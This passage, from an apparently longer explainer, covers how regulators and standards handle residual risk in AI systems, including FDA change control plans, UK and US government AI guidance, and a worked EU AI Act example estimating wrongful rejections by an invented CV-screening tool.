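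The program might speed up the reading of 90 bleeds out of 100 and delay the other 10. It would help more patients than it delayed, but the manufacturer would also need to know how long the delays were and how much harm they did. The manufacturer must then judge the overall residual risk and tell users about any significant residual risks.

This reasoning works less well for hiring. Patients bear the risk of a missed bleed, but they may also benefit from faster readings. With a CV-screening tool, the employer saves time while the rejected applicant bears much of the risk, so the overall benefit would be a weaker justification for her loss.

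The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) examines the evidence for medical devices that need its review before they go on sale. A change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness normally requires another submission, which is awkward for software that improves with new data. In December 2022, Congress let the FDA approve certain changes in advance through a "predetermined change control plan".

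The manufacturer writes the plan, which has three main parts: a description of the intended changes, a protocol for making and testing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks. The maker of the scan program might plan to retrain it on images from new scanners and release the update only if it detects at least 90% of bleeds in a specified test. Extending the program to another kind of stroke would probably need a new submission.

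With such a plan, the FDA accepts a range of future versions it has not seen. Patients may get improvements sooner, but much depends on the test the manufacturer proposed at the start. If the test set has few scans from small hospitals, an update that works badly there could pass.

### Governments' own AI

The UK government's *AI Risk Management Toolkit*, published on 8 September 2026, is guidance for public bodies that build, buy or use AI. A team with technical, legal and other expertise records each risk, its score, its treatment and its owner in a workbook or an existing risk register. The team scores likelihood and impact from 1 to 5 and multiplies them, so a risk with a likelihood of 3 (a probability of 20% to 50%) and an impact of 4 scores 12.

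The method leaves a lot of room for judgement. When a risk has several outcomes, the team may use either the highest impact or a weighted score. Suppose a benefits tool could do catastrophic harm to claimants (5) but cause the department negligible disruption (1). With a likelihood of 3, the highest impact gives a score of 15, but equal weights give 9. A department could therefore lower its score without changing the tool. The toolkit's impact scale also includes media coverage and the department's reputation, so one score can combine harm to claimants with embarrassment to the department.

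The team compares the risk with the department's "risk appetite", the amount of risk the department is willing to take. The departmental board should ideally approve this appetite. The team can then avoid, limit, transfer or accept the risk. Accepting it means taking no further action, and is appropriate when the risk is within the department's tolerance. The guidance hardly uses the term "residual risk", but any risk that remains should fit within the appetite.

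Transferring a risk can make the record look better without improving the result. For poor accuracy, one treatment the toolkit suggests is to make users aware that they rely on the output "at their own risk". That may change who takes the blame, but claimants would suffer the same errors unless users became more careful. The toolkit also suggests tests by people independent of the project team, but Ghanem and Al-Bander point out that it doesn't specify how independent they must be. It encourages departments to share their AI risks with central government teams, but it doesn't set up an outside audit.

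In the United States, an April 2025 memo from the White House budget office (OMB), *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*, directs federal agencies to follow minimum practices for "high-impact" AI. AI is high-impact if its output "serves as a principal basis" for decisions with significant effects on rights or safety, according to Hunton's *OMB Issues Revised Policies on AI Use and Procurement by Federal Agencies*. Agencies had a year to show they were following the practices, as IAPP's *OMB memos outline government's new AI use, procurement standards* reports.

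The agency must test the system before using it and write an impact assessment. FairNow, which sells AI governance software, lists the assessment's contents as the system's purpose, data quality, potential impacts, costs, a reassessment schedule and an independent review. The agency must also monitor the system, train its operators, provide human oversight and offer people remedies or appeals. FairNow's list has no separate item for residual risk, but a reader should be able to work out much of it from the potential impacts and the test results.

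Some systems fall under two sets of rules. The memo presumes that AI performing medically relevant functions in a device is high-impact, according to Mondaq's *White House Memorandum Elaborates on Prior Executive Order*. A federal hospital that bought the scan program would therefore normally have to do its own testing and impact assessment, even if the FDA had already cleared the product. This would partly repeat the manufacturer's work, but the hospital's scanners and patients may differ from those in the manufacturer's tests.

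### The five regimes compared

| Regime | Main documents | Who writes them | Who checks them | Residual risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Risk and impact assessments, treatment plan, statement of applicability | The organisation | Internal auditors and, for a certificate, an outside certifier | Managers accept it, with no level set by the standard |
| NIST framework | Records of risks and responses | The organisation | Nobody, unless a contract or law requires it | The organisation documents unmitigated risks |
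| US bank guidance | Model inventory, validation reports, documented limitations | The bank's developers and validators | Internal audit and bank supervisors | Material risk can remain, so users need to know the limitations |
| Medical devices | Risk management file and, for some AI devices, a change plan | The manufacturer | The FDA or, in the EU, often a notified body | Medical benefits may outweigh it if further controls are not practicable |
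| Governments' own AI | UK risk workbook; US impact assessment | The department or agency | UK: mainly the department itself; US: an independent reviewer and agency officials | UK: within the risk appetite; US: potential impacts, with no separate entry in FairNow's list |

These regimes define risk differently. ISO/IEC 42001 defines it as the "effect of uncertainty", which can be positive, while the bank guidance focuses on financial consequences. The draft European standard leaves out risks to the organisation itself, so a supplier can't just copy its corporate risk register into its EU file. It would have to re-estimate how severe each relevant risk is for the applicant.

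The rules also conflict on when to stop reducing a risk. A British department may accept a risk that is within its tolerance, whereas the AI Act puts design changes first. If a supplier provided the same CV tool to a British department and a French employer, the department could accept the career-break problem at a score of 6, but the supplier might still have to redesign the tool for France.

A generative AI system that assessed loan applicants would fall outside the American bank guidance, but the AI Act lists credit scoring as high-risk whatever the technology. A bank working in both places could need a full technical file to use the system on European customers while American regulators were still preparing their questions.

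## How is a residual risk worked out and recorded?

The AI Act requires a provider to judge every residual risk but gives no method for working it out. The draft standard on risk management, prEN 18228, includes a method, though it could still change. German readers could comment on the draft until 11 November 2026, and CEN-CENELEC has set its publication date as 30 March 2027, about eight months before the Annex III duties begin.

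The draft closely follows ISO 14971, the medical-device standard. Van Vroonhoven, who led the international group responsible for the standard, gives good practical guidance in *Risk management for medical devices and the new ISO 14971*. Most of this advice also applies to AI systems.

This section uses an invented example. A supplier's CV-screening tool assesses 2,000 qualified applicants with career gaps each year, and its first version wrongly rejects 12% of them, or 240 people.

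### From the tool's purpose to the harm

The provider first writes down the intended purpose. Under the draft's definition, this includes what the provider says in its advertising and sales material as well as in the instructions. If the instructions limit the tool to office jobs but the sales team offers it to hospitals for hiring nurses, the risk analysis has to cover nursing jobs too.

The next step is to identify reasonably foreseeable misuse, which is use outside the intended purpose that could result from predictable human behaviour, whether deliberate or not. The supplier in the example writes that a hiring manager may reject low-scoring applicants without reading their CVs. After the ICO's findings, the supplier would struggle to argue that this was unforeseeable.

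The provider then lists the system's characteristics that affect its risks, such as the languages it can read and the past decisions it learned from. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) adds an agent's level of autonomy, meaning which actions it can take without a person. A tool that sends rejection emails by itself needs a different analysis from one that sorts a list.

After this, the file separates four things that people often run together:

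- The hazard is that the model treats a career gap as a sign of a weak candidate.
- The risk scenario is the chain of events that follows. A qualified applicant who took two years off to care for a parent applies, and the model scores her below the threshold.
- The hazardous situation is the one in which she is exposed to the hazard. Her application is now among the low scores, where a manager may reject it unread.
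- The harm is that she loses the interview, and possibly that the employer has discriminated against her.

The draft counts interference with a fundamental right as harm even if the person never finds out. This matters in hiring, where few rejected applicants learn why they were rejected. DIN's *Risikomanagement für Künstliche Intelligenz* (2026), the German edition of the draft, lists an annex with a table of examples linking all four.

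Separating them takes some effort, but it shows where a control could work. Retraining the model acts on the hazard, while a careful recruiter can step in only between the low score and the rejection. Separating them also stops a provider from merging different risks. Van Vroonhoven notes that one hazard can lead to several hazardous situations, and one situation to harms of different severity, and wants manufacturers to assess each separately. If the same model also suggested starting salaries, a career gap could lower a successful applicant's pay, and that risk would need its own entry.

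### The estimate and the test plan

The provider now estimates how likely and how severe each harm is. ISO 14971 lets manufacturers split the probability in two:

P = P1 × P2

P1 is the probability that the hazardous situation occurs, and P2 is the probability that it then leads to harm. For the first version of the CV tool, P1 is 12%. Nobody reads the low-scoring CVs, so P2 is 100%, and all 240 people lose their interviews.

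That figure depends on who counts as qualified. In the example, three experienced recruiters decide this by reading the test CVs without seeing the tool's scores. If all three dislike career gaps, they will call fewer applicants with gaps qualified, and the tool will seem to make fewer mistakes. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues, 2026) lists 488 questions for providers to answer while building such a tool. Several are about the people who label the test data, including how the provider chose them and whether they work for the provider.

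The supplier also needs the error rate for qualified applicants without career gaps. If that rate is 4%, qualified applicants with gaps, at 12%, are three times as likely to lose out. If it is also 12%, the tool is equally bad for both groups, and fixing how it treats career gaps won't help much.

The provider compares the estimate with acceptability criteria that it must have set beforehand. Suppose the supplier's limit is 100 applicants with career gaps wrongly rejected each year. The first version exceeds that limit, so the supplier has to reduce the risk. It records the comparison and the conclusion in the file.

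The draft deals with testing before controls because, under the European Commission's text of Article 9, one purpose of testing is to find the most suitable controls. The file includes a written test plan, which sets out what the provider wants to learn, how and when. Here, the supplier plans to score 300 CVs that it did not use in training, all from qualified people with career gaps. It also plans an ablation test, which removes one feature at a time and measures the effect. Punzi and colleagues suggest this test as evidence for CV scoring. If a score jumps when the supplier fills in only the missing two years, the gap is causing the problem and retraining might fix it.

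### Choosing controls and checking them

According to VDE's *Risk Management for High-risk AI Systems* (2026), an article from the German electrical engineering association, the standard puts safe design first among controls, protective measures second, and information and training for users third. VDE adds that Article 9 itself sets no such priority. That claim is hard to reconcile with the Article's rule that design comes first.

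The supplier therefore begins by retraining the model on data in which career gaps do not predict who was hired. The error rate falls to 7%, or 140 people. The file should also explain why the supplier did not reduce it further, including any other designs it tried, because the Act requires the supplier to reduce the risk as far as is technically feasible.

The figure of 140 is still above the limit, so the supplier adds a protective measure. The software blocks an employer from rejecting a low-scoring applicant with a career gap until a recruiter has opened the CV. Finally, the supplier explains in the instructions how much time employers should allow for this step and how to train the recruiters.

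The provider has to verify that each control is in place and that it works. For the retraining, the supplier checks that the version on sale is the retrained one and that its error rate on the 300 CVs is 7%. The human review is harder to verify. The supplier can confirm that the software opens the CV, but to test whether recruiters notice mistakes, it has to slip wrongly scored CVs into their pile, which requires an employer's cooperation. In trials at two employers, recruiters catch half the errors at the first and a tenth at the second.

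The residual risk is then:

- 140 × 0.5 = 70 people a year if reviewers catch half the errors
- 140 × 0.9 = 126 people a year if they catch a tenth

A result of 70 is within the limit, but 126 exceeds it. The tool is the same in both cases, so the difference comes from the people using it. Reviewers would have to catch about 29% of the errors to bring the number down to 100.

The provider must also check that its controls haven't created new risks. For example, retraining could make the model worse at assessing recent graduates, and a recruiter who reads the CVs may be biased in ways the model wasn't.

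A provider could exaggerate its risk reduction by starting from the risk of a much worse product that it only imagined. Van Vroonhoven discourages manufacturers from estimating the theoretical risk of a device without a control that is always part of its design. Once the supplier sells only the retrained model, the starting figure should therefore be 140. The earlier 240 belongs in the file's history because the supplier measured it on a real version.

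### How uncertain the figures are

The 7% comes from 21 errors in 300 CVs. Another 300 CVs would probably have given a slightly different rate. The Wilson method, a standard calculation, gives a 95% confidence interval of about 4.6% to 10.5%. If the supplier repeated the exercise many times, about 95% of the intervals it calculated this way would contain the true rate. For 2,000 applicants, the interval corresponds to 92 to 209 people before any human review.

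| Error rate | Before review | Reviewers catch half | Reviewers catch a tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.6% (low end) | 92 | 46 | 83 |
| 7% (measured) | 140 | 70 | 126 |
| 10.5% (high end) | 209 | 105 | 188 |

At the high end of the interval, the tool is just over the limit even with the better reviewers. To narrow the interval to about one percentage point either side, the supplier would need roughly 2,500 test CVs, more than the tool receives from such applicants in a year.

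The reviewers' figures are uncertain too. If "half" means they caught 10 of 20 planted errors, the interval runs from about 30% to 70%. These intervals cover only sampling error, and don't account for the possibility that test CVs are tidier than real ones or that recruiters behave better during a trial.

Gasiola, Cen and Zufall (2026) explain in *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* that a cautious assessor would take the upper end of the uncertainty interval, while someone who wants to avoid unnecessary regulation might take the lower end. They worry about "risk hacking", in which providers pick whichever interpretation suits them, and recommend making estimates under several interpretations. It would also help to specify in the test plan which end counts before anyone sees the results.

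The likelihood rating depends even more on which event is assessed. With the better reviewers, a qualified applicant with a career gap has a 3.5% chance of being wrongly rejected, but the chance that the tool wrongly rejects at least one such applicant during the year is almost 100%. Both figures are correct, so if a register records only "unlikely" or "almost certain", readers can't tell which event was rated.

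Rare harms need a different calculation because a test may not find any. Suppose the tool could attach one applicant's score to another's name, and this never happens in 300 trials. The estimated rate is zero, but the true rate could be higher. If the true rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for *p* gives approximately 3/*n*, which statisticians call the rule of three. So 300 trials without a failure are compatible with a rate of 1%, or 20 of the 2,000 applicants. The supplier would need about 30,000 such trials to show that the rate is below 1 in 10,000.

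The trials also have to be independent. If the supplier made its 300 CVs by changing the names on 30 originals, it has much less evidence than 300 independent CVs would provide. Gasiola and colleagues point out that a provider that treats "never observed" as "never happens" has an incentive to collect less data, because doing so can lower its estimated risk.

### The finished entry

With these figures, the supplier can fill in its register.

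| Field | Entry (invented example) |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Scores applications for office jobs; a recruiter makes the decision |
| Foreseeable misuse | Managers reject low scores without reading the CV |
| Hazard | Model treats a career gap as a sign of a weak candidate |
| Risk scenario | Qualified applicant with a gap scores below the threshold |
| Hazardous situation | Her application is among those a manager may reject unread |
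| Harm | She loses the interview; possible discrimination |
| First estimate | Version 1: 12%, or 240 of 2,000 people a year |
| Criterion | No more than 100 people a year, using the high end of the interval |
| Controls | Retraining; compulsory opening of low-scoring CVs with gaps; instructions and training |
| Verification | 21 errors in 300 test CVs; reviewers caught half the errors at one employer and a tenth at another |
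| Residual risk | 70 to 126 people a year; 46 to 188 allowing for sampling error in the 7% |
| Main assumptions | Three recruiters decided who was qualified; 2,000 such applicants a year; test CVs resemble real ones |
| Judgement | Not acceptable. Needs further retraining, or proof that reviewers catch at least 53% of errors |
| Owner and next review | Head of product; before release and after any change to the model |

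The row on assumptions is easy to leave out. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025) recommends logging the assumptions behind every estimate, along with the reasoning, possible biases, the quality of the evidence, and how much the estimate would change if an important assumption changed. In this entry, the reviewers' catch rate affects the result most, so the supplier would learn more from trials at more employers than from measuring the 7% more precisely. The entry should also link each figure to the test report behind it so that readers can check it.

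### Why a score can mislead

In many registers, one number from a risk matrix would replace most of that table. A risk matrix is a grid of likelihood against severity, with squares that are typically green, amber or red. It usually has five ranks on each side, and assessors often multiply the likelihood rank by the severity rank, as in the UK government's toolkit.

Suppose the supplier's matrix gives a likelihood score of 2 to rates from 1% to 5%, 3 to rates up to 20%, and 4 to rates up to 50%. It gives a lost interview a severity score of 3. The first version of the tool, at 12%, scores 3 × 3 = 9. The retrained version, at 7%, also scores 9. A manager who watched only the score would conclude that retraining had achieved nothing, although 100 fewer people lose an interview. With the weaker reviewers, the rate is 6.3% and the score is still 9. With the better reviewers, the rate falls to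 3.5% and the score drops to 6.

A more basic problem with multiplying ranks is that they show order but not distance. A severity of 4 is worse than a severity of 2, but nobody has established that it is twice as bad. Suppose harm could be measured in units, and a severity of 3 stood for 10 units and a severity of 5 for 100. A risk with a 4% chance of 100 units has an expected harm of 4. If its likelihood rank is 2, it scores 2 × 5 = 10. A risk with a 30% chance of 10 units has an expected harm of only 3, but if its likelihood rank is 4, it scores 4 × 3 = 12, so the matrix puts the smaller risk first.

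Specialists in other fields have made the same objection. The *PTCOG Treatment Efficiency Subcommittee Risk Assessment Report on Patient-Specific Quality Assurance* (2026), on radiotherapy, warns that when a score multiplies ranks for severity, occurrence and detection, statements such as "twice the risk" lack formal validity, many combinations produce the same score, and a higher score need not mean a higher risk. *Warnings based on risk matrices* (2025) traces a similar criticism of matrices to a 2008 paper by Cox. It argues that people can use a matrix coherently if it models the risk adequately and they don't just multiply certainty by severity.

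Some writers defend risk matrices, mainly on practical grounds. *A Structured Framework for Prioritizing Unsafe Control Actions in STPA* (2025), a study of electric aircraft that take off vertically, calls them the most widely used risk tool. It argues that they are simple to understand and encourage discussion, and that standards in several fields recommend them for setting priorities. It also accepts that traditional matrices have glaring weaknesses and builds a modified one. This defence is reasonable when a team has to choose which ten of its 80 risks to examine first, but much weaker when the score becomes the reason for releasing a product. Van Vroonhoven, who includes a chart of this kind for medical devices, stresses that the chart "by itself is not the criteria".

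Providers still need ranks, though, because many harms to rights have no natural unit. The draft's definition of severity doesn't require a number, and Gasiola and colleagues explain that one is hard to find because a loss of privacy may leave no visible trace, people value the same loss differently, and the effects may spread to millions of others. Money can measure harm to some rights. For example, an EU court awarded €400 to a man whose personal data the Commission had unlawfully transferred abroad. But it would be odd to put a price on free expression, and the Commission said in its impact assessment for the AI Act that it couldn't measure the effect on fundamental rights, at least in money.

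One proposal is to rank severity by how far a system interferes with a right, as courts already do when they decide that one right outweighs another. *AI Harmonics* (2025) also favours ranked categories, because the difference in severity between, say, psychological and financial harm may not be measurable. Neither approach justifies multiplying the ranks afterwards.

Gasiola and colleagues think the Act implies a "severity-first" method. An assessor judges how serious a harm would be before judging how likely it is, so a grave harm stays in the register even if it is very unlikely. For the CV tool, the supplier could state the severity in words and give the number of people affected beside it, without combining the two.

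### The whole system and the final review

Even when the residual risk for every entry is acceptable, the provider must also evaluate the overall residual risk, because several small risks can add up to a large one. Suppose the supplier's register has two more entries, with 60 people a year still wrongly rejected because of foreign qualifications and 50 because of unusual CV layouts. Adding the 70 rejected because of career gaps gives 180 people a year, though the real total could be lower because some applicants will be in more than one group.

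It could also be much higher. Van Vroonhoven mentions a single control that has to deal with two independent risks. If the supplier relies on the same recruiters to catch all three kinds of error, a busy month would tire them and raise all three numbers at once. Adding up the rows of the register would miss this, because each row is calculated on the assumption that the recruiters are doing their job.

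If the overall residual risk is acceptable, the provider tells users what risks remain. Van Vroonhoven separates this disclosure from safety instructions, which are a control. For example, a safety instruction for a CV-screening tool might be "Read every low-scoring CV with a career gap." The disclosure would tell the employer that, before human review, the tool wrongly rejected 7% of qualified applicants with career gaps in a test of 300. VDE says the provider may not put the system on the market if the overall residual risk is not acceptable.

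Before release, the provider reviews whether it carried out its plan. Under ISO 14971, it records this review in a risk management report, which someone with the appropriate authority signs. The report is short compared with the rest of the file, and busy readers may read nothing else, so it should include the range of 46 to 188 as well as the 70.

### When the tool or its use changes

The last step in the draft, monitoring after release, has no end date. Van Vroonhoven says a manufacturer must actively look for information instead of waiting for complaints, and then ask whether there is a new hazard, whether an old estimate still holds, and whether better technology has become available. For AI systems, VDE specifically names the event logs as a source of this information.

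Suppose the supplier retrains the model again, gets an error rate of 5% in a much larger test, and releases it. Assuming that reviewers catch errors as often as the better ones do, the supplier estimates that 50 people a year will still be wrongly rejected. Six months later, a sample of rejected CVs shows that reviewers across all employers catch only 20% of the errors, which raises the estimate to 80. The supplier records the new estimate and the reason for the change, and keeps the old estimate with its date. The tool is still within its limit, but by a smaller margin.

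Then a large new customer signs up, and the number of qualified applicants with career gaps rises from 2,000 to 5,000. The tool hasn't changed and its error rate is still 4%, but it now wrongly rejects 200 people a year, which is over the limit of 100. If the supplier had set the limit at 5% of these applicants instead, the entry would still pass.

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) notes that most mature safety-critical industries compare the risk before and after controls against a stable baseline. A baseline for an AI system is harder to keep stable, because the system's users, its inputs and the model itself can all change within months. BSI, the British standards body, sells separate guidance on applying ISO 14971 to machine learning, which covers retraining and "model drift", the gradual loss of accuracy as real-world data becomes less like the training data.

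The problem is worse when the provider builds its tool on another company's general-purpose model. Punzi and colleagues examined this arrangement in recruitment. The model's developer must prepare detailed documentation for the authorities, including how it trained the model and why it made its main design choices, but the provider of the CV tool is entitled only to a less detailed subset. The two companies could agree in writing that the provider gets more, but a small provider may have little bargaining power with a large AI developer.

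Such a supplier has to estimate its risks largely from the outside. It can feed CVs into the model and study the scores, but may not think to test for a weakness that the training data would have made obvious. With an open model, it could also analyse which features of a CV drive the score.

The developer may also update the model without the supplier's involvement. Punzi and colleagues recommend version controls, a fallback if the model fails, and monitoring for unusual scores. The supplier should also rerun its test CVs after every update, because the error rate in its register was measured on the old version.

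## Who decides that the remaining risk is acceptable?

In the European Commission's online text, Article 9(5) of the AI Act requires the residual risk from each hazard and the overall residual risk to be "judged to be acceptable". It doesn't specify who makes this judgment or what level of risk is acceptable. In practice the provider decides, because it runs the risk management process and, for most Annex III systems, also assesses its own compliance. The draft standard from CEN-CENELEC also leaves the criteria to the provider.

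*Acceptable risks in Europe's proposed AI Act* (Fraser and Bello y Villarino, 2023) compared other wordings that the EU's legislators considered before the final negotiations. The Commission had proposed that providers reduce risks "as far as possible". The Parliament wanted each risk "reasonably judged to be acceptable", with experts and outside stakeholders involved where relevant. The final Article 9(5) includes the Parliament's phrase "as far as technically feasible" for design changes, but leaves out "reasonably" and the involvement of outside stakeholders.

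### Ways to draw the line

The simplest criterion is a numerical limit. The supplier of the CV tool allowed it to wrongly reject at most 100 applicants with career gaps per year, and anyone who has the test results can check whether the tool meets that limit. But the check can't show whether 100 was the right limit. With a limit of 200, the supplier could have released the version it had to hold back. Teichmann notes in *Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act* (2026) that the Act sets no numerical thresholds for harms such as bias or loss of privacy.

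British safety law instead expects companies to reduce risks until they are "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. A company may skip a precaution only if the burden is grossly disproportionate to the risk. Suppose another round of retraining would cost €30,000 and save 20 applicants a year from losing an interview, which is €1,500 per applicant in the first year. The supplier would have to retrain the model unless €1,500 was grossly more than an interview is worth. The supplier therefore has to state the trade-off, but it would pay for the retraining and also decides what an interview is worth.

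It isn't clear that the AI Act allows this calculation. Teichmann reads Article 9(5) as a version of ALARP, and Article 9(3) gives him some support because it covers only risks that providers can "reasonably" reduce. But "technically feasible" doesn't refer to cost, and the history of medical-device regulation also counts against his reading. In 2010 the Commission objected to the medical-device standard, ISO 14971, because it treated "as far as possible" as equivalent to ALARP. ISO then clarified that manufacturers in Europe had to reduce every risk regardless of economic considerations.

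According to Fraser and Bello y Villarino, the industry group for notified bodies then reported uncertainty about where to stop reducing risk, and one piece of published advice told manufacturers to put their economic analysis in a separate document. This doesn't show how many did so, but it suggests that a ban on considering cost can lead manufacturers to leave the calculation out of the file while still doing it. Fraser and Bello y Villarino prefer ALARP, partly because it requires the company to defend its reasoning openly.

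Another method is to compare the system with what it replaces. If recruiters who read every CV wrongly reject 6% of qualified applicants with career gaps, a tool that wrongly rejects 3.5% after human review looks like an improvement. But the tool's error rate may still be too high, because the recruiters may have been discriminating for years. Also, an applicant whom one recruiter overlooks may do well with the next, while several employers using the same tool may all reject her for the same reason.

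Medical-device makers can also balance risks against benefits. Fraser and Bello y Villarino cite an example in ISO's guidance of an electrosurgical unit, a device that operates on tissue with an electric current. Lowering its power reduces the risk, but below a certain level the device no longer works, so the manufacturer doesn't have to lower the power that much. The Parliament wanted AI providers to weigh their controls against a system's benefits, but the final Article 9 doesn't mention benefits.

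Finally, the provider can judge the remaining risk against the state of the art, which the CEN-CENELEC draft describes as what people currently and generally accept as good practice in technology. If most providers have learned to stop their models from penalising career gaps, one that hasn't can hardly call the remaining risk acceptable. Teichmann concludes that residual risk has to shrink as techniques improve.

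That seems too optimistic, because good practice can also get worse. Fraser and Bello y Villarino cite Google's decision in early 2023 to "recalibrate" the level of AI risk it would accept, which they attribute to competition from OpenAI. If smaller companies copy the largest ones, competition between a few firms could lower the standard for everyone.

A provider that can choose freely among these methods could pick whichever one its system passes, so it should record its choice before testing.

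### Should the provider choose?

Providers have a good argument against fixed legal limits. A single permitted error rate for uses as different as exam scoring and face recognition would be arbitrary. Providers also know which designs they tried, how those designs performed and where their test data are weak. An official who set a limit without that knowledge might ban a useful tool or approve a bad one.

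The main objection is that the provider makes a value judgement on behalf of people who bear the harm and have no say. Fraser and Bello y Villarino add that commercial providers have an interest in settling doubtful points in whichever way costs them less. They quote the Commission's own 2000 statement that judging acceptable risk for society is "an eminently political responsibility". Even judges, who have the authority to weigh competing interests, find such decisions difficult.

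Each side is right about a different part of the decision. The supplier is best placed to estimate that its tool will wrongly reject 70 people a year, but this doesn't help it decide how many wrongful rejections applicants should have to tolerate. Somebody else could set or at least approve the limit, and leave the measuring to the supplier.

It is less clear who that should be. Standards bodies already influence the decision, but Fraser and Bello y Villarino describe them as typically made up of technology industry insiders with little experience of human rights. Most of the experts consulted by the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, identified prohibitive barriers to civil society taking part in setting the standards. The institute thought that neither the Act nor its standards were likely to settle the hard political questions, and the draft sets no acceptable levels of risk,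 which supports that prediction. In November 2026 the EU's ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission to be more open about how the AI standards are developed, according to the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

Regulators have more political legitimacy, but they have given providers little help so far. The Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026 cover only whether a system counts as high-risk, and guidance on compliance is to follow (Bollard, King and colleagues, 2026, *High Risk AI System Guidance Published*). Fraser and Bello y Villarino would like regulators to publish principles for these judgements and affected groups to contribute to them.

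A provider can consult people without waiting for this. iTeh Standards' *prEN 18286*, a summary of the draft standard on quality management, lists an annex on consulting interested parties about fundamental rights. The annex is informative, so providers can conform to the standard without following it. The CV tool's supplier could ask a carers' charity and an equality body whether 100 wrongful rejections a year are defensible. A supplier may be reluctant to ask, because they might say no.

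### When the harm is to a fundamental right

Manufacturers have long accepted small risks of injury in return for useful products, but this trade-off is harder to apply to rights. A post on Oxford Law Blogs (2025) describes the Act's acceptance of residual risk as "the idiom of product safety, not a bill of rights". *AI Agents Under EU Law* reports that no other standards under the EU's product-safety framework have to cover fundamental rights in this way, and that covering them is a new challenge for the bodies that assess conformity.

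EU law sometimes allows an interference with a right in return for a benefit. Under the Charter of Fundamental Rights, the interference must be set out in law, respect the essence of the right, and be necessary and proportionate to a public interest or to the protection of other people's rights. The AI Act contains such trade-offs. For example, it generally bans the police from using live face recognition in public places but makes exceptions for purposes such as finding missing people. Gasiola and colleagues explain these exceptions as a balance between the harm to rights and an important public interest or another right.

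In those cases the legislator did the balancing. A supplier has no such authority to weigh applicants' right to equal treatment against the hours its customers save, and the benefit is mostly private. If career gaps are more common among women, the CV tool may discriminate indirectly, even if it never uses an applicant's sex. EU law permits indirect discrimination only if it has a legitimate aim and the means are appropriate and necessary. Teichmann thinks systematic discrimination would probably be an unacceptable residual risk because it conflicts with the right to equal treatment.

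The supplier therefore needs to check whether the effect on women is lawful before it counts wrongful rejections, because staying below 100 doesn't make an unlawful effect lawful. If the effect is lawful, the supplier still has to reduce the risk as far as is technically feasible and then apply its limit.

An informative annex to the CEN-CENELEC draft covers how the protection of rights varies and how to set acceptability criteria for interferences with them. Another informative annex covers objective evidence for the criteria, which the draft defines as data supporting the existence or truth of something, whether from observation, measurement, tests or other means. For the CV tool, this could include court rulings on career breaks and the error rates of human recruiters. Such evidence would make the supplier's limit less arbitrary, but no measurement can show how many wrongful rejections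 are fair.

*The European Union's AI Act*, a handbook chapter, warns that the Act may protect fundamental rights far less than it promises. This warning should be taken seriously because providers can set their own criteria for acceptable risk. However, a provider's judgement under Article 9 doesn't override discrimination law, so a rejected applicant could still sue even if the provider had properly judged the risk acceptable.

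Some deployers will also have to do their own fundamental rights impact assessment. A council that used the CV tool, for example, could reach a stricter judgement than the supplier. On 16 November 2026 the Commission published a draft template for the assessment, which the AI Office wrote with input from the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights. Anyone can comment on the draft until 15 January 2027 (European Commission, *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment*).

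### How small risks add up

A series of reasonable approvals can produce an unreasonable total. Suppose a system has twenty independent hazards, each with a 1% chance of causing harm in a given year, and the provider accepts any hazard at or below 1%. All twenty pass. The chance that none of them causes harm is 0.99 multiplied by itself twenty times, so the chance that at least one does is:

1 − 0.99²⁰ ≈ 0.18, or 18%

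Over five years, this rises to about 63%. To keep the total at 1% a year, the provider would need a limit of about 0.05% for each hazard.

The calculation assumes that the hazards are independent. If one fault always set off all twenty, the yearly chance of any harm would be only 1%, but all twenty harms would happen together. A provider that looks only at the chance of at least one harm would wrongly prefer this arrangement.

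Separate approvals also let a provider get a large risk accepted by dividing it up. If a CV tool wrongly rejected 180 people a year because of career gaps, it would fail a limit of 100 per hazard. But if the provider listed gaps for childcare, illness and unemployment as three hazards, with 60 people each, all three would pass. This is one reason the Act also requires a judgement on the overall residual risk. The CEN-CENELEC draft has a separate clause on setting the criteria for this judgement, and the provider should set them before anyone starts approving individual hazards.

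The remaining risks can't always be added together, because the harms may be of different kinds. For example, nobody can usefully add 50 lost interviews to one leak of applicants' medical details. The supplier could instead set one limit on total wrongful rejections and another on leaks, and have one person or committee look at both.

### Who signs, and what the record should contain

Article 9 doesn't specify who must sign. The CEN-CENELEC draft makes management responsible for the policy for setting acceptability criteria, and defines top management as the people who direct and control the provider at the highest level. According to the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), the code for developers of general-purpose models separates risk oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. A similar separation would suit the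 CV tool, because its head of product owns the career-gap risk but also wants to release the tool on time. Someone more senior should decide whether to accept the risk.

A signature alone gives later readers little to check. Punzi and colleagues suggest asking providers how they define "acceptable residual risk", which risks they can't reasonably reduce, and why. The record below gives the definition used for the retrained CV tool, which had a 5% error rate, along with the objections and the circumstances in which the decision would lapse.

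| Field | Entry (invented example) |
|---|---|
| Decision | Release the retrained model, for office jobs only |
| Who bears the risk | Qualified applicants with career gaps |
| Criterion | At most 100 wrongful rejections a year, using the high end of the interval; set by the board before testing, after consulting a carers' charity |
| Evidence | 75 errors in 1,500 test CVs; reviewers caught half the errors at one employer and a tenth at another |
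| Residual risk | 50 people a year, or 62 at the high end, if reviewers catch half the errors |
| Reason | Within the limit; two other designs made more errors; lawyers found no unlawful discrimination |
| Dissent | The head of testing thinks the assumption about reviewers is too generous. At the weaker employer's rate, the high end is 112 |
| Signed by | Chief executive |
| Expiry | Twelve months after signature |
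| Reopen if | Reviewers catch fewer than 20% of errors; more than 3,000 such applicants a year; the model or its purpose changes; a court rules against a similar tool |

The dissent is probably the most useful entry for a later reader, because it identifies the assumption most likely to be wrong. The chief executive may have good reasons to overrule the head of testing, but the record should give them. Without the dissent, an auditor would see 62 against a limit of 100 and might not look further.

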